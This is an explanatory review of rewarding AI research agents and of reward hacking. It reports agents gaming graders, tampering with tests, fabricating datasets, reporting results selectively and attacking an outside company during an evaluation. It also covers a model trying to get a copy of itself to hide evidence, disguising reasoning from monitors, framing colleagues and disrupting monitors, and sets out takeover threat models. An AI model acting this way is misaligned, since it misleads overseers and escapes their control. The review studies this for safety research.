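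They ran the programs for real in about 10% of the groups and used the results to correct the predictions. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 usually score 0.5, for example, the method treats a prediction of 0.8 as 0.5. It also gives the groups with real scores more weight when the predictions become less reliable. The larger of their two agents, with 9 billion weights, had these results on contests it had not practised on:

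| Source of rewards | GPU-hours | Average position (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 |
| Real scores | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions corrected with real scores | 349 | 21.6 |

The uncorrected predictions were useful, but less so than real scores. Simply mixing in the real scores was not enough either, giving only 16.8. Surprisingly, the corrected predictions did better than real scores, though this may be partly luck. Even matching real scores with 30% of the computing would be a good result.

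Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model can end up from the best possible average score:

remaining gap ≤ ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

Here T is the number of updates, B is the predictor's largest systematic error, and σ measures its random error. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second doesn't depend on T, so more training can't remove it if the predictor is uncorrected. In their analysis, the correction shrinks this term as real scores accumulate.

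The correction changes the size of the predictions but not their order, so D would still have the highest prediction in the example with four proposals. The agent could learn that D is bad only from groups with real scores. In LM2LM, a new record can change the order directly, as it did for NanoChat.

### What a predictor learns from past experiments

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict the results of experiments. Several of these researchers also worked on LM2LM. The team collected 2,653 experiments from nine environments, which cover pretraining, later training on mathematics and code, and ways of running a finished model faster. The experiments used 171,862 GPU-hours.

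Their main measure is the rank correlation between predicted and real gains, which is 1 if the predictions put the experiments in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the real one. In five of the environments, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same environment. Records from other environments helped less. In five pretraining environments, they raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73, and in two of the five the improvement was small enough to be chance.

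A laboratory mostly needs to know which few experiments to run. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude choose 3 out of 16 candidates and compared the best of the three with the best of all 16. In the pretraining environments, the best of three random choices was on average 11.1 thousandths of a bit per byte worse than the best of all 16. The gap was 2.5 thousandths when Claude chose without records and 1.2 when it had records from other environments. Most of the improvement came from Claude's prior knowledge of training, and the records roughly halved the remaining gap. Predicting all 16 results cost about $6.30, while running one typical experiment cost roughly $127.

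Records from other environments can also lead to wrong predictions. Muon is an optimiser that improves many training recipes, but NanoChat's recipe already uses it. A simple statistical method that looked up similar changes in other environments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve NanoChat's result by 18 thousandths. The variant made it worse by 36 thousandths. Claude had predicted that it would be worse by 35 thousandths without seeing any records, presumably because it could tell from the recipe that NanoChat already used Muon.

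Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in one environment. The weakest model with experiment records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning raised Claude's result only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89 even with the least reasoning. If this holds more widely, a company's archive of experiments, including the failures, could improve predictions more than a better model would, and the companies that have run the most experiments would have an advantage.

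These correlations probably overstate how reliable a predictor would be as a source of rewards. The candidates came from a fixed list, and nobody had trained a model to produce candidates that the predictor would rate highly. Lin and colleagues' predictor with fixed records also started out well. Wang and colleagues tested transfer between environments only for pretraining small autoregressive models.

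### Rewards from written criteria

Predicting a result requires a measurable result and past measurements to learn from. Many research questions have neither. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and scored the plans against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

The criteria came from published papers. A language model read each paper and described the problem it addressed, without the solution. It also listed 15 features that a good plan should have, and a second model cut the list to ten. This produced 6,872 research goals in machine learning. One goal was to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Some of its criteria, such as full automation, repeated requirements in the goal. Others, such as learning by trial and error, came from the paper's solution.

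The model in training, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. The grader was a fixed copy of the same model, which also saw the criteria and a summary of the paper's solution. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one, so a model can give useful scores to plans that it could not have written itself. A criterion counted only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general standards, including being specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. The reward was

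reward = (criteria met / total criteria) − penalty

where the penalty was 1 for a plan of more than 750 words. A plan that met seven of ten criteria scored 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had become much longer during training. A longer plan has more chances to meet each criterion, and AI graders tend to prefer long answers anyway.

They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 on a scale of 1 to 10. They also considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan.

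On more specific questions, the experts preferred the trained model's plan 77% of the time for meeting the requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The training had made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out. One reason is that the grader was poor at judging cost. During training, it rated the plans as more and more efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, rated them as less efficient.

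After about 120 updates, the grader's overall scores kept rising but Claude's did not, and the plans began to include unnecessary details that may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from update 100. A laboratory training the most capable model available would have no stronger model for this check, and they say it would need human experts instead.

Expert judgement is a better test than the grader's own score. The experts thought 73% of the time that the trained model's plans would lead to better results, but nobody carried out the plans to check. Experienced researchers can be wrong about what will work, as the unsuccessful human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study showed.

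Criteria taken from papers can also penalise a good plan for differing from the published method. A plan that improved the tool instructions without trial and error would lose a point even if it worked better. And because the criteria describe projects that ended in a paper, a model trained on them gets little practice in recognising questions that aren't worth pursuing.

Goel and colleagues also trained models on goals from medicine and from recent preprints in eight fields. Three leading AI models scored the plans higher after training, with relative increases of 12 to 22%. In machine learning, where the researchers could compare such AI judges with the experts, agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If both sides had chosen each plan equally often, that would mean they agreed about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

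In machine learning, developers could run a sample of the highest-scoring plans and correct the grader, as Lin and colleagues did with their predictor. In medicine, testing each plan could require a clinical trial, so a mistake in the grading criteria might affect training for years before anyone found it.

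## How rewards for results encourage cheating

A grader never measures exactly what people want. In the speedrun, people want a better way to train language models, but the grader measures one small model's prediction error after 25 minutes. A better method usually lowers the error, but so does giving the small model access to the text it should be predicting, which improves the score without improving the method. Some proposals did this in Si and colleagues' early tests.

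This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives older examples from systems that couldn't read instructions or choose to break them. A simulated claw that had to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the person judging the attempt. A model trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

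Research agents can read instructions, so some of their behavior can be called cheating. METR (2026) says a model is cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. A predictor can also create a gap between score and result without anyone breaking a rule if it overrates a proposal, as GPT-6 Sol did with NanoChat.

### Why research leaves room for cheating

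When the answer to a mathematics problem is known, a grader only has to compare numbers. In research nobody knows the answer yet, so the grader measures signs of success, such as a lower error or a faster program. An agent can sometimes produce these signs without achieving the intended result.

The agent also produces much of its own evidence. It may load the data, decide which part to test on, write the code that calculates the score and report the result. A shortcut at any of these steps changes the score, and a grader that sees only the final number can't detect it. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with ordinary instructions that neither invited nor forbade cheating. It found reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% for tasks that required a specific working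 program.

Researchers also hope for surprising results, and a grader's mistake can look just like one. The same number of mistakes does much more damage when real successes are rare. Suppose 2 of 1,000 proposals really make a program ten times faster, and 10 others trick the grader into reporting the same speed-up. Only one in six of the apparent breakthroughs is real. If instead 200 proposals brought a real gain of a few percent and 10 others faked one, 95% of the apparent gains would be real.

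### Cheating that training reinforces

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the designers wanted it. The effect is strongest on hard tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it can't yet solve, and one gets full marks by tampering with a test. If that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the GRPO formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of 2.65. If four of the other attempts had succeeded honestly, the cheating attempt and each honest one would have had an advantage of 0.77.

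80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers in effect train models to be aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. When a problem is very hard, convincing people may be easier than solving it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests small models in an environment that records the true reward separately from the reward used in training. Cheating began when the true reward stopped rising in two Qwen models, and when it fell in two others. This fits the idea that cheating takes over when honest attempts no longer bring improvement, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. The models later cheated on other programming problems too, but less often on the harder ones, probably because cheating on those was more difficult.

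Evidence from larger models supports this. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested whether OpenAI's o3 would follow people's instructions or the grader's preferences when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and more so as training progressed. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that links reinforcement learning after pretraining with higher rates of reward hacking.

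### Cheating that search selects

A search can produce cheating even if the model's weights never change. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 exploits a fault in the grader by accident. A search that makes 4,000 proposals has a 98% chance of including at least one such proposal. If the exploit earns the highest score, the search will keep it and build on it.

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolutionary search with language models to write faster GPU kernels. The company advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but the median in its technical report was only 1.52 times across the 186 of 250 tasks on which the system succeeded. The advertised figures therefore came from the extreme results, which are also where grading errors accumulate, because the search selects for high scores whether or not they are correct.

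Some extreme gains are genuine. Sakana reported a speed-up of at least 50 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the standard method needs n³ multiplications, while a program that skips the zeros needs only n², which is a thousand times fewer when n is 1,000. A very large gain is a reason to check for cheating, but someone has to read the program to tell whether the gain is genuine.

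Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reported that a Twitter user had found some of Sakana's kernels to be bogus. Sakana's system had found a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which sometimes let a kernel avoid the check for correct answers. According to a statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company found that its system could exploit other weaknesses too. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and promised to revise its results.

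*KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark for such kernels, lists common problems of this kind. Some programs call an existing library routine instead of doing the work in a new kernel. Others contain a new kernel but never run it. Some do nothing and pass because the grader reads an answer already in memory.

The language models in Sakana's system may have learned to cheat during their earlier training. But the search would have kept an exploit whether it was accidental or deliberate, so the kernels are not good evidence of what the models were trying to do.

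### Instructions that leave room for it

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule that nobody stated. If the instructions say only to get the highest score, looking up a published solution may seem reasonable.

Graders can also mistake normal work for cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tests models on twenty programming tasks and flags suspicious patterns, including searches through the system's files. One task was to repair a program that would not build. Every model searched the system's configuration, which is part of the repair, so the flagged searches are better read as ordinary engineering.

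If cheating came mainly from unclear instructions, a plain prohibition should nearly end it. METR tried this in 2025 by varying what it told a model, and Rogero reprints the results:

| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

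Rogero's table doesn't give the number of attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the model cheated in most attempts even when the instructions clearly told it not to, which misunderstanding can't explain. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may respond differently. METR still thinks the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

### Misleading results from automated scientists

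Research can be misleading even when nobody tampers with the grader. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The researchers invented a problem that the systems' language models could not have seen before. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, and the system had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

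To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of them. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with the reversed answers. A clearly higher score would suggest that the method had learned from the test data.

Neither system did this. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71% where the limit was 70%, but its code showed that it had tested on only part of the data, and that part could have contained fewer reversed answers. In another run, it made up a dataset to save time. The resulting papers mentioned neither fact. AI Scientist-v2 also used smaller or invented datasets in several runs and sometimes failed to say so. A person who knowingly published a paper like that could be accused of research misconduct.

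Luo and colleagues also let the systems choose 4 of 20 datasets to test a method on. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, even though the order was random. That is careless but doesn't make the results look better. More worryingly, AI Scientist-v2 chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best earlier score for each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not.

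Selective reporting was the clearest problem. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments and swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound procedure would still have selected that experiment, because test data should not affect the choice. Both systems instead tended to pick whichever experiment had the best test score.

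Reporting only the winning method can inflate a paper's results even if every experiment is run honestly. The best of many scores is partly luck, as in Karpathy's search, so the reported improvement may not exist.

People had built the selection procedure and given it access to the test scores, so the design is at least partly at fault. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only the most flattering measures, although the choice of measure sometimes depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. More recent agents can also be more honest, as in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, where both agents dropped their impressive claims when experiments failed.

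A reader would have trouble noticing these problems. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, and it was right 51% of the time with only the finished papers and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. A journal that receives only the paper therefore lacks most of the useful evidence.

### How often the models of 2026 cheat

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

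The result depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon could therefore be below, equal to or above 16 hours, depending on how cheating is counted.

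METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR therefore considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

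OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

Other results from 2026 show a lot of cheating on difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark, and the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

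*Coding or Cheating?*, which used the same Claude model in November, concludes instead that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking people had reported in earlier ones. The tasks differ, and the definitions of reward hacking may differ too. Many programmers would look up a published fix if nobody had told them not to. A small test can also miss fairly rare behaviour. If Claude had three attempts at each of the twenty tasks, even a record with no cheating would be compatible with a cheating rate of up to 5%.

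It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, two comparisons found that they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and another found the opposite. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. A more capable model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly and still cheat on the harder tasks people give it next. Comparing cheating rates therefore reveals little about the models unless the tasks were about equally hard for each of them.

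Cheating can also affect people who have nothing to do with the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how their work was scored.

### What better graders can and can't show

Much of this cheating exploits faults that people can repair. A grader for kernels can clear the memory before each test and confirm that the new kernel actually runs. Scaling Intelligence Lab also advises checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. For example, adding two lists of a billion four-byte numbers means reading 8 billion bytes and writing 4 billion. A chip that can move 2 trillion bytes a second needs at least 6 milliseconds for that, so a program that appears to finish in 1 millisecond can't have done the work.

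Graders can also keep some tests hidden. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the score an agent is trying to raise with its performance on realistic tasks hidden from it. If only the visible score improves, the agent may have learned to exploit the test.

Huang and colleagues found a tenfold difference between types of task, which suggests that checkable results matter a great deal, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Luo and colleagues' comparison is more direct, because the auditor examined the same research with and without the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. METR's experiment with instructions is less encouraging, because the clearest prohibitions lowered the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

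Fixes can also lead to new workarounds. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub and agents then tried to get around the block with other commands. He accepts that stronger tests reduce reward hacking but thinks preventing every form of it is usually impossible.

All these studies can count only the cheating that somebody detects:

observed rate = true rate × share of cheating detected

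Suppose that agents cheat in 30% of attempts and the grader catches 90% of these, so the observed rate is 27%. After a repair, they cheat in 20% of attempts, but the remaining methods are subtler and the grader catches only 30% of them. The observed rate falls to 6%. Cheating seems to have dropped by more than three-quarters, when it has dropped by a third.

Developers can estimate what share of cheating the grader detects by planting known examples and counting how many it finds. But they can plant only methods somebody has already thought of, so the estimate may be too high for new methods.

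GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassured METR because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported one incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

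Although this argument makes rare cheating suspicious, a fall in cheating is more believable if the developer repaired the tasks than if it punished the model whenever a monitor saw cheating in its written reasoning. Rogero notes that such punishment can teach models to disguise their reasoning while they continue to cheat. METR credits OpenAI for deciding not to train against this reasoning. It adds that testing a model before release can't establish whether the model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

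## Whether research training produces wider goals

A model that learns to tamper with one test may have learned only that trick. It may also have learned something more general, such as looking for weaknesses in any grader or getting around any obstacle to a result. The difference matters because people will use research agents on tasks their training didn't cover, often with internet access and a large computing budget.

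*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a model as having a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. It calls a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long periods, on large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Acquiring computing power wherever possible, because it usually helps, would be a much broader goal than the narrow one of lowering the prediction error in one 25-minute speedrun attempt.

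### From research tasks to conflict with people

The argument that research training produces broad and unwanted goals has five steps:

1. Developers reward models for solving long problems that nobody has solved before.
2. Solving them takes planning, persistence and resources, and AI research also takes knowledge of how models are trained.
3. Training strengthens whatever produced the success.
4. The strengthened traits carry over to other settings.
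5. In some of those settings, the traits conflict with human oversight.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, presents a version of this argument as a story about an imaginary company. The company trains a "scientist model" to do any research that a person could do at a computer, which would make it a form of Karnofsky's PASTA. The model learns to predict text and video and to imitate people. It then practises mathematics, games, programming and business advice through reinforcement learning, with people judging much of its work. Cotra makes three assumptions:

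- *Racing forward*: companies build the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could overpower humanity.
- *Training scales far*: larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce a system that can do frontier research by itself.
- *Naive safety effort*: companies work hard to prevent everyday misbehaviour but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

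She thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. She considers the one about scaling plausible, but uses the other two only as a starting point, without claiming they are true. So a company that pauses training or adds safeguards makes the world less like the case she analyses, but does not refute her argument.

Ngo and colleagues tie the argument to experiments on neural networks and suggest specific ways training could produce a goal nobody intended.

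### Planning around obstacles

Some safety researchers make the stronger claim that hard, original science itself requires a system to behave as if it were pursuing outcomes. Nobody can write down the steps to an unknown result in advance, so developers have to specify the result and let the system find the steps. The obstacles also differ each time. A project with 20 stages, each of which can go wrong in 10 ways, has 10²⁰ possible histories, far too many for a system to memorise a response to each. It is much more efficient to work out a response when a problem appears, by checking which action leads towards the result.

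Current research agents do this unevenly. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, they kept working on engineering faults but gave up easily on scientific ideas.

However, a system can plan without having goals in the outside world. A program that plays Go plans many moves ahead, but its training doesn't reward it for considering the computer it runs on, which would only take time away from the game. Proving a theorem or speeding up a GPU kernel is similar, because the whole problem fits inside the computer and a program can check the answer. A model could become extremely good at such work without any tendency to influence people or acquire money.

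The comparison with Go is weaker for agents that have a command line and an internet connection. Go has a fixed list of legal moves, while an agent with these tools can do things its developers never considered. When OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation, their tools let them act beyond the evaluation's stated limits. Whether a research task stays bounded therefore depends on the agent's access as well as the question it has to answer.

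Ngo and colleagues think that broad goals may appear when developers train models directly on tasks that take a long time or allow many strategies, such as original scientific research. They also suggest that a broad goal can be simpler for a network to represent than a narrow one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to follow instructions in English, but it also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" may have been easier to learn than "follow instructions, but only in English".

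### Gathering resources

Computing power, money and access to other systems help with almost any project, so acquiring them is an instrumental goal, a means to many different aims.

A theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, summarised by Ngo and colleagues, makes the idea precise. It defines the power of a situation as the average value an agent could get from it across a wide range of possible goals. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, the single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three is worth 0.75. The best of all four outcomes is on the path with three options 75% of the time. The theorem shows that, in many environments, the best strategies for most randomly chosen goals lead towards situations with more options.

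But the goals that training produces are not random, and training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. In the speedrun environment, every proposal gets the same computing power, so a model cannot earn reward by obtaining more. If agents in another environment could find extra computing power, and scored higher when they did, training would reinforce searching for it.

According to Ngo and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model discovered a configuration mistake in its programming environment that gave it access to the software running its test machines. It used this access to read hidden information and complete its task in an unintended way. Here o1 clearly used a resource as a means, but this is not evidence that it would seek such access when it had no task to complete.

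A means can turn into an end during training, at least in a simple game. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each with its own key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. An agent that valued only open boxes and one that also valued keys would have behaved alike in training and earned the same rewards.

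The same thing could happen with computing power if most successful attempts at research tasks involved acquiring more of it. Ngo and colleagues consider this a possible route to unwanted goals, but applying a result from a toy game to a large language model is an inference.

### Learning how models are trained

Cotra popularised the term situational awareness for a model's ability to use knowledge of what it is, how people train it and what they are looking for. She describes a spectrum from a video game character, which has no such knowledge, to a university student who knows a professor's political leanings and adjusts an essay to suit them. GPT-3 falls between the two, since it could state that it was a language model from OpenAI but could not use that fact consistently.

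Ngo and colleagues stress that researchers can test a model's situational awareness without deciding whether it is conscious. They gave GPT-4 difficult questions about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. Situational awareness also requires the model to use these facts when it chooses what to do.

A model that does AI research learns an unusual amount about its own situation. Designing batteries requires knowledge of chemistry, but automating AI research involves writing reward programs, designing training tasks and perhaps building the web pages on which people rate answers. Cotra argues that a model can't do this work without understanding its own situation in detail.

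A language model would still learn about machine learning and its own situation if AI research were removed from its training. Training data includes internet text about machine learning, and developers tell models what they are so that they can be better assistants. Situational awareness also has harmless uses. For example, a model that can recognize the limits of its knowledge can estimate more accurately how likely it is to be right. Training on AI research probably adds skill in applying this knowledge about AI, but nobody has measured how much.

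Cotra worries that this knowledge helps a model with "playing the training game", her term for behaving in whatever way looks best to the graders. Suppose graders wrongly reject 5 of every 100 correct results because they expected something else. A model that always reports the truth earns 95 points, while one that reports what the graders expect in those five cases earns 100. Better graders and penalties for lying reduce the gap, but Cotra thinks honesty can at best match the other strategy, and earns less if even a few such cases remain.

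A system can also adapt to its graders without understanding them. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Through selection alone, some evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopping the unwanted behaviour during the test and resuming it afterwards.

### What training strengthens

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Turner criticised the idea that a trained model will try to maximise its reward. In his account, reward only strengthens whatever computation came before it. If a model debugs a program patiently and the program then scores well, training makes patient debugging more likely. This does not mean that the model has acquired a desire for high scores, which may never appear in its input.

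This objection is a problem for the most dramatic part of Cotra's story, in which a powerful model takes control of the computers that record its rewards. It is less of a problem for the claim that training strengthens whatever produced success, including tampering with a test, because that claim is close to Turner's own view.

Cotra replies to this kind of objection by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. A model might similarly end up with motives only distantly connected to reward. She expects most such motives to be easier to satisfy without human control, so she still predicts a takeover attempt.

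How far reinforcement learning makes a model attend to its grader is partly a question for experiments. OpenAI and Apollo Research's finding that o3 increasingly favoured its grader came from versions of the model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe the method. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. According to one set, graders preferred a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leaders preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure is

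grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed OpenAI's leaders instead, and about zero if it ignored both. Comparing the two copies matters because a single set of documents might make comprehensions more common just by mentioning them often.

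The gap grew over the training run. The gaps stayed comparatively small and flat when the researchers left out the grader and set users, leaders and an invented European law against one another. To check the method, they also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

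The growing gap counts against the view that reward leaves a model with habits and no interest in the grader. But the measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that pursues approval for some other purpose, and choosing a style of loop is far less extreme than taking over a data centre. The run also covered general capabilities, so it doesn't show whether research tasks have a stronger effect than others.

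### Counting the possible goals

Cotra thinks training could also produce a model that really wants to help people, but she does not expect this by default. To keep its reward high, a helpful model would still have had to please mistaken graders, so it would have behaved like models with many other goals. Helpfulness is therefore only one of many goals that fit the training equally well. She does think it more likely than a completely random goal, because a tendency to help would have earned reward early in training.

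Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting arguments of this kind would also predict that neural networks never work on new data. Suppose a network learns the answers to some yes-or-no questions and then faces 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways to answer them, all consistent with what it learned, and only one is entirely right. Yet trained networks often do well on new questions, because training strongly favours some patterns over others. The number of possible goals is therefore weak evidence of which goal a model will have.

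Their point is sound, but it doesn't show that training favours the goals developers intend. The agent that kept collecting keys generalised competently, but towards the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues add that training selects for low error and for patterns that are simple to represent, and that a desirable goal need not be the simplest. Cotra considers it risky to rely on this selection happening to produce goals that suit people.

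The dispute also affects the theorem about power, which averages over random goals. If training favours a small and unusual set of goals, the theorem's claim about "most goals" may not apply to any of them. Counting goals cannot show whether training does this, so the most useful evidence comes from models that learned one kind of behaviour and were then tested in different situations.

### Teaching models to cheat

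In an early study of this kind, Anthropic examined in a controlled setting how gaming a task's rules might develop into more worrying behaviour. According to Ngo and colleagues, models that had earned rewards for milder exploits occasionally went on to edit their own reward function, which they had never practised. Ngo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that recent evidence suggests reward hacking is "highly generalizable".

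In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary training. They let a model learn to cheat in programming environments that the company used to train its real products, and the model then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

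They used problems from programming contests and made the grader vulnerable to three exploits. These included ending the program early with a signal that normally means success, and returning an object that evaluates as equal to any correct answer. Some models received instructions that described the exploits and prohibited their use. Others trained beforehand on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits.

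The models with descriptions in their instructions learned to cheat in most versions of the experiment, despite the prohibition. Among those that had only read the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not. Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of wider misbehaviour. The table shows how often the Olmo models trained on documents misbehaved, on average and in two of the tests:

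| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The framing test accounts for most of these averages. Without it, the first run's 12.8% would fall to 2.4%. Frequently framing a colleague in one scenario is worrying, but it is a much narrower change than misbehaving across all six tests.

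Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others that had the same reinforcement learning but no opportunity to cheat. Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more than its counterpart. The difference for Olmo 7B was less certain, because its counterpart's behavior had also worsened somewhat. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the descriptions in the instructions, all four models learned to cheat, but the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than before.

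The documents themselves are another possible cause. Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model scored worse after training on them, before any reinforcement learning. The Anthropic team had not seen this in its own model. Some of the later misbehaviour in the open models may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for cheating.

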